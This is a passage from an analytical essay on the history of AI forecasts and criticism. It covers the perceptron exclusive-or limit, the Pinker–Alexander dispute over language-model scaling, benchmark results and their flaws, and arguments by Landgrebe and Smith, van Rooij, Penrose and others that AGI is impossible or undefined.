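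A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ahead ten moves (five by each side) means examining 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵, positions. That would take 160 days at Deep Blue's top speed. But a program can skip any line of play that its search has already shown an opponent would not allow. If it considers the best moves first, this roughly halves the exponent, leaving about 2 × 35⁵ positions, which Deep Blue could examine in half a second. Real programs do less well than this ideal, but Lighthill's exponential, like the one in Campbell's Moon rocket, depended heavily on the design.

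The combinatorial explosion was still a serious obstacle for programs that had little knowledge to guide their search. Lighthill was also right that programs which worked in tiny artificial worlds, such as a table with a few coloured blocks, would not simply scale up to the real world.

James Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but he saw little value in research meant to connect the two, such as building general-purpose robots. After his report, British funding for AI shrank to a few universities. He also expected automation and brain research to drift apart, a prediction that has held up poorly. Neural networks began as simplified models of the brain, and engineers now use them to automate factory work, translation and the reading of scans.

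### The exclusive-or theorem

Lighthill wrote when few people were working on neural networks, partly because of a mathematical result. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT studied networks with a single layer of trained connections. The simplest has one unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t:

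w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

Suppose we want the unit to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. The four possible pairs of inputs give four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four conditions, so training cannot find one that does.

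Minsky and Papert proved a more general result about machines in which fixed detectors each receive part of an image and one trained unit combines their outputs. Such a machine can determine whether an image has an odd or even number of dots only if at least one detector receives the entire image. Exclusive-or is the same problem for an image with only two places where a dot can appear.

Adding a layer of two units between the inputs and the output removes the limit. Unit A fires when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, which means at least one input is on. Unit B fires when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, which means both are on. The output unit fires when A − B > 0.5.

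| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert knew this. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of such units could compute any logical function. But researchers lacked a good way to train the middle layer, called a hidden layer, because the data include the correct final output but not the correct outputs for A and B. Minsky and Papert thought the question deserved research, but reported their "intuitive judgment" that extending the theory to more layers would be "sterile". Many readers took the book as a verdict on all neural networks.

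In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in a network's output to find how much each connection contributed to it. Their networks learned exclusive-or from examples. The theorem about single layers still holds, but the intuition about deeper networks was wrong and had no mathematical support.

### Trophies on a table

A similar dispute arose over large language models, neural networks trained to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, in 2020. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found that they failed at simple problems, such as counting the trophies on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published many examples of such mistakes. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that larger models would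 not make them.

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog (Aaronson, 2022), includes an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker. Asked whether each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the last one, Pinker answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". Like Marcus and Davis, he argued that these systems had no internal model of the world and that enormous training sets could at best compensate for this. He also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one.

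The observation about briefs was out of date within a year. In March 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that relied on OpenAI's ChatGPT, and in June a judge fined them because the brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. People had started to use the models for real work, but the models still made the kind of mistake that Marcus and Pinker had warned about.

In a 2026 open letter to Pinker, Alexander writes that Pinker began doubting further progress in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI at the time could not work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". GPT-4 could count the trophies, and later models solved much harder problems. Alexander concludes that we should expect each generation to be better than the last, and that there is no compelling argument for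 a ceiling just below human ability.

He is right that the blunders described GPT-3 fairly but were a poor guide to what GPT-4 could do. But Pinker hedged his 2022 answer, and "improve exponentially" is too vague to score unless someone says what is supposed to grow. Having no argument for a ceiling is also weaker than having evidence that no ceiling is near. Fusion's triple product doubled every two years for almost four decades and then stopped, for reasons that had little to do with plasma physics.

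The newer systems differ from GPT-3 in more than size. Their makers have trained them to reason step by step and let them run programs and look things up. Pinker had contrasted enlarging the networks with adding other mechanisms, such as a knowledge database and a way of reasoning with propositions, and Marcus had long argued for combining networks with explicit reasoning. Marcus can therefore claim some credit for the direction engineers took, although the systems still have a large network at their core. The failures were fixable, but it is unclear from this history how much of the improvement came from scale, which matters for judging the routes to AGI.

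### Pinker's reply

Pinker conceded part of the point before Alexander's letter appeared. In late September 2026 he turned down Alexander's invitation to a public debate and wrote a letter instead. In it he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. He had written in 2022 that GPT-3 refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks that predictions of doom may do more harm than good. He continued the argument at length that November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*.

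Pinker's main argument never depended on GPT-3's blunders. He holds that intelligence is a set of mechanisms, each good at some problems and bad at others, and not a quantity that a machine can simply have more of. In the 2022 essay he said that even a GPT without blunders would not be approaching AGI, a term he considers meaningless. In his view, Marcus and Davis were testing the hypothesis that human language works as GPT-3 does. A child learns to speak in about three years, while GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech. Fixing the blunders would not affect that evidence, so Pinker can reasonably deny that he moved the goalposts on the question about human language. On the engineering question, he did express doubt that the blunders would go away, and they later did.

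Aaronson tried to avoid the problem of definition with the example of a computer that simulates Einstein's brain a thousand times faster than the original ran. He argued that nearly everyone would call it superintelligent, so whether anyone can build it is an engineering question. Pinker answered that a constant speed-up barely helps when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If every extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a search that runs a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more bits. Aaronson replied that the simulated Einstein would have Einstein's talent for finding the right theories, so he would not need to search them all.

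Pinker's stronger point is that science also has to wait for experiments. Telescopes and clinical trials would still take time to produce data, so a scientist who worked a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster. This would limit an AI's discoveries much more in medicine than in mathematics, where proofs don't require experiments.

To defend the idea of general intelligence, Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in language models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, as people do on IQ tests, so it is reasonable to say that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. The study is weaker evidence about abilities that none of the tests measure.

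### Three tests that did not last

Researchers have tried to replace collections of blunders with tests that AI systems would find hard for years. Three recent ones had short lives:

| Test | Best AI score near its launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 5% (March 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (September 2026) |
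| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a corrected set (September 2026) |

The ARC Prize Foundation, an American non-profit, designed both ARC tests to be easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and how to reach it. People can solve all of them. The score falls when a system needs more moves than people do, so a score of 0.5 per cent does not mean that the system finished one game in two hundred.

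By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two results for the same model on the same day. Each was obtained with a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what it keeps in memory between moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which every company's model can use, and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare models, since the others did not have those features. The higher figure is more relevant to whether any machine can play these games, because the memory software is part of the machine.

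FrontierMath Tier 4 originally contained 50 research-level mathematics problems, which the research organisation Epoch AI collected from professional mathematicians. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems after finding errors in 42 per cent of problems across all FrontierMath tiers, so the early and late scores are not strictly comparable. But the corrections alone cannot explain a rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent. GPT-6 Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

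High scores like these do not establish general ability. Companies know what a famous test looks like and can train their models on similar puzzles. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, though Epoch kept some back to check for such training. Tests also use tasks that can be stated briefly and marked quickly, which leaves out most of what people do at work. The ARC Prize Foundation did not claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

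*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and that no single number can capture it without arbitrary choices. An AI may therefore do brilliantly on an IQ test but lack other abilities we would expect of a person with that score. For the same reason, a very capable AI may fail at something any child can do, and one such failure does not prove that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. On this view, neither Marcus's trophies nor GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent can settle whether a machine is generally intelligent.

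### Two claimed proofs

Success at original mathematics would be harder to dismiss as the result of preparing for a test. In 2022 Aaronson listed original mathematics among the abilities that language models might or might not have by the end of the decade. Alexander writes in his letter that an internal OpenAI model "recently solved Navier-Stokes". The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the open problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop infinite speeds. OpenAI announced the result in September 2026, and Alexander gives no evidence that other mathematicians have confirmed it.

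Later that autumn Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which govern how prime numbers are distributed. Common Dreams described the claim as unverified. Even if the proof is correct, it would still be unclear how much of it was Claude's work.

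Serious people have long offered mistaken proofs for both problems. Mukhtarbay Otelbayev announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 2014 but later acknowledged an error. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, one of the leading mathematicians of his generation, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that other mathematicians did not accept. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each problem, waits at least two years after publication before considering payment. Computer checking can shorten the wait. If someone writes a proof in a formal language, a program can verify every step, and people only have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

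Alexander's case against Pinker holds without either result, because models' performance on FrontierMath already shows that they can do mathematics far beyond adding trophies. Confirming either result would matter more for Pinker's wider argument, because it would show how far an AI can get in a science where researchers don't have to wait for experiments.

### No machine, this method, this system

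Dreyfus, Minsky and Papert, and Marcus are often listed together as people who were wrong about AI, although they made very different claims. The boldest claim is that no machine can do a given task. Dreyfus said this of digital computers and translation, and engineers refuted him by building translators. Past failures discredit this kind of claim when the critic picks a particular skill and argues only from how people do it. Deep Blue, for example, did not need to see the board as a grandmaster does. A theorem about all machines would be a stronger argument, and several people claim to have one that rules out AGI.

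Claims that a particular method cannot produce an ability have held up much better than claims that no method can. A single-layer network cannot compute exclusive-or, hand-written rules did not produce common sense, and blind search does run into the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described. Many other approaches to AI failed and were forgotten, so the record of such claims is probably better than the famous cases suggest. The critics went wrong when they extended a sound argument to methods it did not cover. Minsky and Papert's intuition that deeper networks would also be limited resembles Newcomb's reasoning from the problems of enlarging one aeroplane design to aeroplanes in general. Anyone who says today that language models cannot lead to AGI has to specify whether that includes models that run programs, keep notes and learn from trial and error.

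When critics said that an AI system did not do something, they were usually right, and anyone with access to the system could check. GPT-3, for example, miscounted trophies. Such reports helped engineers find and fix the faults, and they still protect people who might otherwise trust a machine with a legal brief. But they have been poor forecasts of what later systems could do, since GPT-4 appeared less than three years after GPT-3, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in under six months.

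## Arguments that AGI is impossible or undefined

Anyone who claims to have proved that AGI is impossible has to explain why the human brain doesn't refute the proof. The argument from the brain has three premises:

1. Human brains have general intelligence.
2. Brains are physical systems.
3. People can compute what a physical system does, or reproduce it in some other way.

If all of these are true, people could in principle build a machine with general intelligence.

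Critics reject different parts of this argument. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) doubts that humans have general intelligence in any sense that mathematics can define. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) call themselves strict materialists but deny that anyone can model a brain well enough to reproduce its intelligence. The physicist Roger Penrose also denies that a computer could reproduce human intelligence, because he thinks the brain depends on physics that no computer can simulate. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant that thinking is a form of computation but argue that machines can't acquire it by learning from data, because the learning would take far too long.

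None of these critics denies that the brain is physical. They mostly dispute how much its existence proves about whether AGI can be built. Similarly, Joseph LeConte knew that birds fly but could still reasonably ask whether an engine would ever match their muscles.

### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith first made their case in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. The argument has four steps:

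1. A computer runs algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. A partial model is not enough, because intelligence requires the whole system to work.

They conclude that no computer will ever have general intelligence, however fast it is.

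Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its parts depend on one another, several forces act on it at once, and energy keeps flowing through it, so that it never settles into equilibrium. Such a system also evolves and behaves differently in different contexts, and no fixed set of variables describes all the states it could be in. They count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems, and contrast these with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations.

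This definition covers the weather, which forecasters model well enough to be useful several days ahead. Landgrebe and Smith allow such partial models, so their conclusion depends on the claim that a partial model can't be intelligent. Their evidence is that drugs and psychiatric illness impair people's thinking while disrupting only part of the brain. This shows that a human brain needs most of its parts in working order, but other intelligent systems may not need the same parts, just as aeroplanes don't need the feathers that birds use to fly.

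### Ergodicity

The mathematical core of their argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over a long time, along a single history, equals its average across all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average across all possible histories grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over a long game a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round.

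After 100 rounds, players who each started with £100 have an average of about £13,150, while the median player has 52 pence. A few enormous winners account for the average, so someone who knew only that figure would badly mispredict how much almost everyone ends up with.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A learning program adjusts itself to reduce its average error on n training examples:

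R̂ = (1/n) × (error on example 1 + … + error on example n)

People who train a program hope that R̂, its average error on the training examples, is close to R, its average error on cases it has not seen. Statistical theory supports this hope when the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. According to Landgrebe and Smith, people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so life always produces cases from outside the training distribution. If they are right, a low training error guarantees nothing about later performance.

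Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee disappears when the distribution changes, but the gamble shows that this is a separate problem from non-ergodicity. The player's wealth is non-ergodic, yet the odds are the same in every round. A program that learned the odds from old rounds would be right about new ones, and could calculate what happens to the typical player as easily as we just did. They reply that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. That may be so, but then something other than non-ergodicity must explain why real systems can't be modelled mathematically, and they need to prove that it does.

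The lack of a guarantee that something will work also does not show that it is impossible. Nobody can guarantee that a newly qualified doctor will cope with an unfamiliar disease, but many do.

### Simulating a brain

David Deutsch gave the strongest version of the premise that people can compute physical systems. In 1985 he proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't perfectly simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a quantum computer that could. If the brain is a finite physical system that obeys quantum mechanics, such a computer could simulate it to any desired precision. Landgrebe and Smith give three replies to this argument.

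They point out that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and add that modern physics gives us good models of nature mainly in artificial or highly idealised conditions. The principle is unproven, but this only weakens the argument for AGI. Anyone who claims that AGI is impossible needs the principle to be false for brains.

They also say that a simulation needs a starting state and the exact equations of motion. For a brain, that means the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information. Nobody can measure this, and perhaps nobody ever will, so we shouldn't expect a particle-by-particle copy of somebody's brain. But nobody can measure the exact state of a glass of water either, and engineers design pumps without tracking individual molecules. A brain that is a degree warmer, or has lost a few thousand cells,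 still thinks. So intelligence can't depend on the exact state of every particle, and a much coarser description might be enough, though nobody has shown which details it could leave out.

Finally, Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and would not be a model that predicts an open environment. But a person also has only one history. If a simulated Einstein did what Einstein might have done next, few people would object that he couldn't predict everything around him, since the original couldn't either.

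### Performing without a model

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they say the human brain has it. They also say nobody can model those processes mathematically. Together, these claims imply that a physical system can cope with the world without a complete mathematical model of it. A machine might therefore do the same, unless something about machines prevents it.

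The builders of such a machine might not need a model of the brain either. Natural selection produced brains without a model of anything. The Wright brothers needed measurements of lift and drag, but no theory of how a bird's muscles work. AGI, as defined at the start, is an ability to do intellectual work, so a system that did the work would qualify however it was built.

Landgrebe and Smith can answer that a computer always runs some model, whether a person wrote it or a program found it during training. They call language models "huge implicit models". But if trained networks count as models, then people can model a system without understanding it, and the limits of human mathematics are no longer an obvious barrier. Their argument then depends on the claim that no training process will ever find a network that performs well enough, and whether that is true depends on what trained networks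 turn out to do.

The second edition of their book adds an argument about practical intelligence, the skill that unconsciously guides much of what people do. They say nobody could ever supply training data for it. People do find it hard to describe how they balance on a bicycle. But a robot may not need those descriptions, because it can produce its own data by trying and falling over, much as the Wrights learned to balance a glider.

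### What they say about test scores

Test scores are the usual evidence of what trained networks can do. Landgrebe and Smith argue that many of the tests are unreliable, and their best example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real software projects. Leading models scored nearly 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had checked. OpenAI stopped reporting these scores in February 2026, after its audit of 138 problems that a strong model often failed found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

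SWE-bench Pro includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen in training. When it came out in 2025, leading models scored only about 23 per cent. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, so the lack of memorised answers explains only part of the low score. Newer models have scored higher.

The flaws can make models look better or worse than they are. A model that has memorised an answer gets credit it doesn't deserve, but some of the faulty tests rejected correct solutions.

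Landgrebe and Smith find similar problems elsewhere. When researchers hid incorrect answer options in multiple-choice questions, some models could still guess them, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. These are cases of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

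They rightly don't treat any of this as evidence that AGI is impossible, since a faulty test can't show that the ability it was meant to measure is absent. But they predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines can't handle "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already false, because models handle long paragraphs typed by users, and almost any such paragraph is a new sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

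Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean new kinds of situations. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing this because its games are unfamiliar, and AI systems quickly got better at them. Landgrebe and Smith could object that companies can train their systems on similar games, but they would then have to say how new a situation must be for success in it to count against their argument.

### The intractability proof

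Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her colleagues take a different approach. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person might do in it, b. They then make her task much easier than a real engineer's:

- Her data contain no errors, and she can draw as many examples as she has time for.
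- She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that behaves in a human-like way does exist, and it is short enough to fit in her computer's memory.
- Her program only has to do slightly better than chance, and she only has to succeed some of the time.

In symbols, her program A has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is therefore the chance that a random guess is right. The margin ε may shrink as situations get more complex, but not too quickly.

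van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that even this is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows explosively with the complexity of the situations. Suppose that each additional bit in the description of a situation doubled the work. A 100-bit situation would take about 10³⁰ steps, which would keep a computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second busy for 40,000 years. Another 20 bits would raise that to about 42 billion years.

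Their proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of pairs, each with a string of bits and a single answer bit. Either a short, fast program can predict the answer from the string every time, or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that no one has found a fast way to solve. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

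Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on fresh pairs. If the program beat chance, a pattern would exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, there would almost certainly be none. She would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so she can't have such a method.

Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude from this that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" that look human until someone tests them carefully. They apply the same conclusion to large parts of human thought, such as language and reasoning.

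### The distribution in the proof

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap between what the proof covers and what the paper claims. Dr Ingenia wants to learn from one particular source of data, human behaviour, but the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a fast program could generate. A learning method that works on human behaviour might fail on those pairs, in which case she couldn't use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof needs a method that works "regardless of the distribution", in the words of its appendix.

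Nobody has such a method, and computer scientists have known for decades that some sources cannot be learned in practice. A good encryption program, for example, produces output that looks random to anyone without the key. Human behaviour has far more structure than encrypted output. For instance, someone learning to predict chess players' moves can start by ruling out illegal ones.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour with photographs. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same steps would "prove" that no program can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. Neural networks learned to do that in 2012. The steps would even "prove" that no program can learn to separate dark pictures from bright ones.

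Van Rooij and her colleagues say that their idealised conditions put a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task, because an actual engineer has worse data and less freedom. But they also made the task harder by requiring success on every source of data, so the limit doesn't follow. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language research, summarised a talk by van Rooij with the qualification that the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a type of network. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet were designed to detect the same small patterns in every part of an image, which suits photographs but would be useless for encrypted data.

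Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including the unlearnable ones, so human behaviour contains the hard cases too. Guerzhoy answers that people can hold very little in their heads and usually do long calculations on paper. Learning becomes easier if the data include those written steps. Without them, the hard cases become unnatural tasks, like predicting the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret key.

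The theorem is also unlikely to be true of human behaviour. Language models predict the next word a person wrote far better than chance, even after thousands of words of context. Writing the next word is human behaviour in a fairly complex situation, and the theorem requires predictions only slightly better than chance. Van Rooij and her colleagues could reply that a result about growth doesn't determine what happens at any particular size. That is correct, but it also means they can't infer that human-level situations are already too large.

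The other difficulty is that children learn much of human behaviour from a limited number of examples in under twenty years. Evolution gave their brains a structure that makes this possible, and Dr Ingenia may use any method, including one with a helpful structure built in. Finding such a structure may be very hard, but children show that at least one exists.

Even if the proof were repaired, it would apply only to imitating human behaviour. A program can prepare tax returns correctly without reproducing a tax lawyer's mistakes or boredom. Van Rooij and her colleagues have a stronger case when they deny that AGI is inevitable. Nobody has proved that it is, as Guerzhoy agrees, and he doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

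### Penrose and Gödel

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statements. The philosopher John Lucas (1961) and Penrose (1989) argued that a human mathematician can see that such a statement is true even though it can't be proved from the rules. A computer follows formal rules, so on this view the mathematician can do something that no computer can.

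The standard answer is that the mathematician knows only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent. People may be able to tell whether a short list of rules is consistent. If rules governed a human brain, nobody would know whether they were consistent, and people contradict themselves often enough to make it doubtful. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently say that the sentence is true, but that isn't evidence of how intelligent he is.

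*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) uses Gödel's method to prove a narrower result. Suppose that a system A takes any program and outputs "stops", "never stops" or "don't know". Someone then writes a program G that runs A on G itself. If A outputs "stops", G runs forever, and otherwise G stops. If A never makes a false claim, it can't output "stops" for G, so G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that G stops, but A can never give that answer.

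They conclude that no system can at once be perfectly accurate, be trusted to be so, and solve every problem that a human can provably solve. This matters to people who want a guarantee that an AI is never wrong. It doesn't rule out AGI, because human experts make mistakes too, and an AI could do their work while making occasional ones. Even if Penrose is right that brains use some physical process that computers can't simulate, engineers might learn to build another kind of thinking machine that uses it too.

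### Whether "AGI" names anything

Other critics say that no one can answer whether AGI can be built, because the term has no fixed meaning. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* collects some of the definitions in use. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, says he has no one-sentence definition. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly defined AGI by a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is easy to measure, but it is the wrong test, since a narrow product could earn as much if enough people wanted it.

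Majumdar argues that the usual short definitions of AGI can't be fixed. "Human-level" fails because people differ enormously in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks for comparing them with machines. Humans are not general in a formal sense either, since they are adapted to a narrow range of problems and fail at long sums that a pocket calculator can do. "Able to solve any problem" fails because no general method can solve some problems, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop.

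His own definition requires a speaker to specify four things: a family of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, a measure of success, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. Without these, he says, a claim that a system is AGI is "not false but undefined".

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the mix of tasks used to test it. Suppose the bar for AGI is an 80 per cent success rate, and a system succeeds at 95 per cent of desk tasks and 40 per cent of tasks that require weeks of planning. The system passes with 89.5 per cent (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40) if desk tasks make up nine-tenths of the mix, but fails with 67.5 per cent if they make up half.

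Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system. But if the measure is an average success rate, replacing 1 per cent of the tasks can change it by at most one percentage point, so a small change can disqualify only a system that barely passes.

The vagueness of the term "AGI" is a good reason to distrust an announcement that AGI has arrived, but a weaker reason to dismiss the subject. "Practical flying machine" was also a vague term in 1901. People could have disagreed about whether a flight of 120 feet counted, but an airliner clearly would have. A vague definition of AGI can likewise be enough to decide the clear cases.

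Forecasters can also avoid the term "AGI" by filling in Majumdar's blanks. Someone might predict that by the end of 2030 an AI system will complete, without help, at least 80 per cent of a random sample of programming jobs that take a skilled person a week, for less than that person's wages. People who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on whether such a forecast came true. A government that wants to know about jobs or cyberattacks needs forecasts of this kind more than a date for AGI.

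Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly decide for every possible system whether it is AGI, even once the blanks are filled in. But nobody needs a method that works for every possible system. We can test a particular one on randomly chosen tasks, and we judge human candidates on much less evidence than such a test can provide. If the system succeeds at 900 of 1,000 tasks, its true success rate on that mix is very probably between 88 and 92 per cent.

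A critic also can't consistently argue both that AGI is undefined and that it has been proved impossible, because proving something impossible requires first defining it.

### AGI as hype

A final group of critics asks who benefits when people believe in AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes ordinary hype from "deep hype". Ordinary hype makes short-term promises that people can check fairly quickly. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined future time, which makes it nearly impossible to check and can keep investors interested for much longer. He thinks deep hype depends on "sociotechnical fictions", products of the imagination that people don't recognise as fiction because they come from scientists and engineers. These fictions are particularly useful to venture capitalists, who bet on products that don't exist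 yet.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who played down the harm data centres do to the climate by saying that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway. According to the institute, the reasoning is that AGI has a better chance of solving it. The institute argues that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing into ever larger computer systems and gives governments an excuse not to deal with the harm that existing AI does. Nordmann similarly complains that imagined futures take attention away from present problems.

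The best-known version is Heaven's (2025) MIT Technology Review essay, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, which calls a smarter-than-human machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". According to Mind Matters' *At tech mag*, he calls belief in AGI a conspiracy theory rather than just a sales pitch because enthusiasts sincerely believe in it and ignore evidence against it. He also asks what happens to their case if AI stops getting better. NYU Tandon's *AGI's ETA* reports that Julian Togelius, a professor there, calls AGI a convenient fiction.

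These critics give us good reason to discount what companies say. Suppose a company has a 95 per cent chance of announcing that AGI is close if that is true, and an 80 per cent chance if it is false, because investors like to hear it. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that AGI was close should raise that to only about 12 per cent after the announcement, which therefore provides almost no evidence.

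A company's financial interest in AGI is not evidence that AGI is far away, though. In this example the estimate still went up slightly, and it would have stayed the same if the company would have made the claim whether or not AGI was near. The Wrights hoped to sell their aeroplanes to armies, and the aeroplanes still flew. People who play down AGI can have financial interests too, including Huang, who sells AI chips.

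Venture capital also can't explain where the idea came from. Herbert Simon was a professor when he made his forecast in 1965, and he gave a date that others could check. Belsunces Gonçalves is right that people can keep believing a promise with no date after any disappointment, but asking for a date solves that problem.

These critics need evidence about the technology itself to show that AGI is a fiction rather than a useful promise that might be true, and they mostly take that evidence from other sources. Belsunces Gonçalves writes in his abstract that AGI lacks "technical feasibility", but in his introduction he says only that its feasibility is controversial and cites earlier work by Landgrebe and Smith, among others. leaf.dance's *Are you feeling it?*, a repost of Heaven's essay, quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor's remark that, unlike computers and the internet, "AGI doesn't exist".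 Computers didn't exist in 1930 either, so the remark doesn't show that AGI can't be built.

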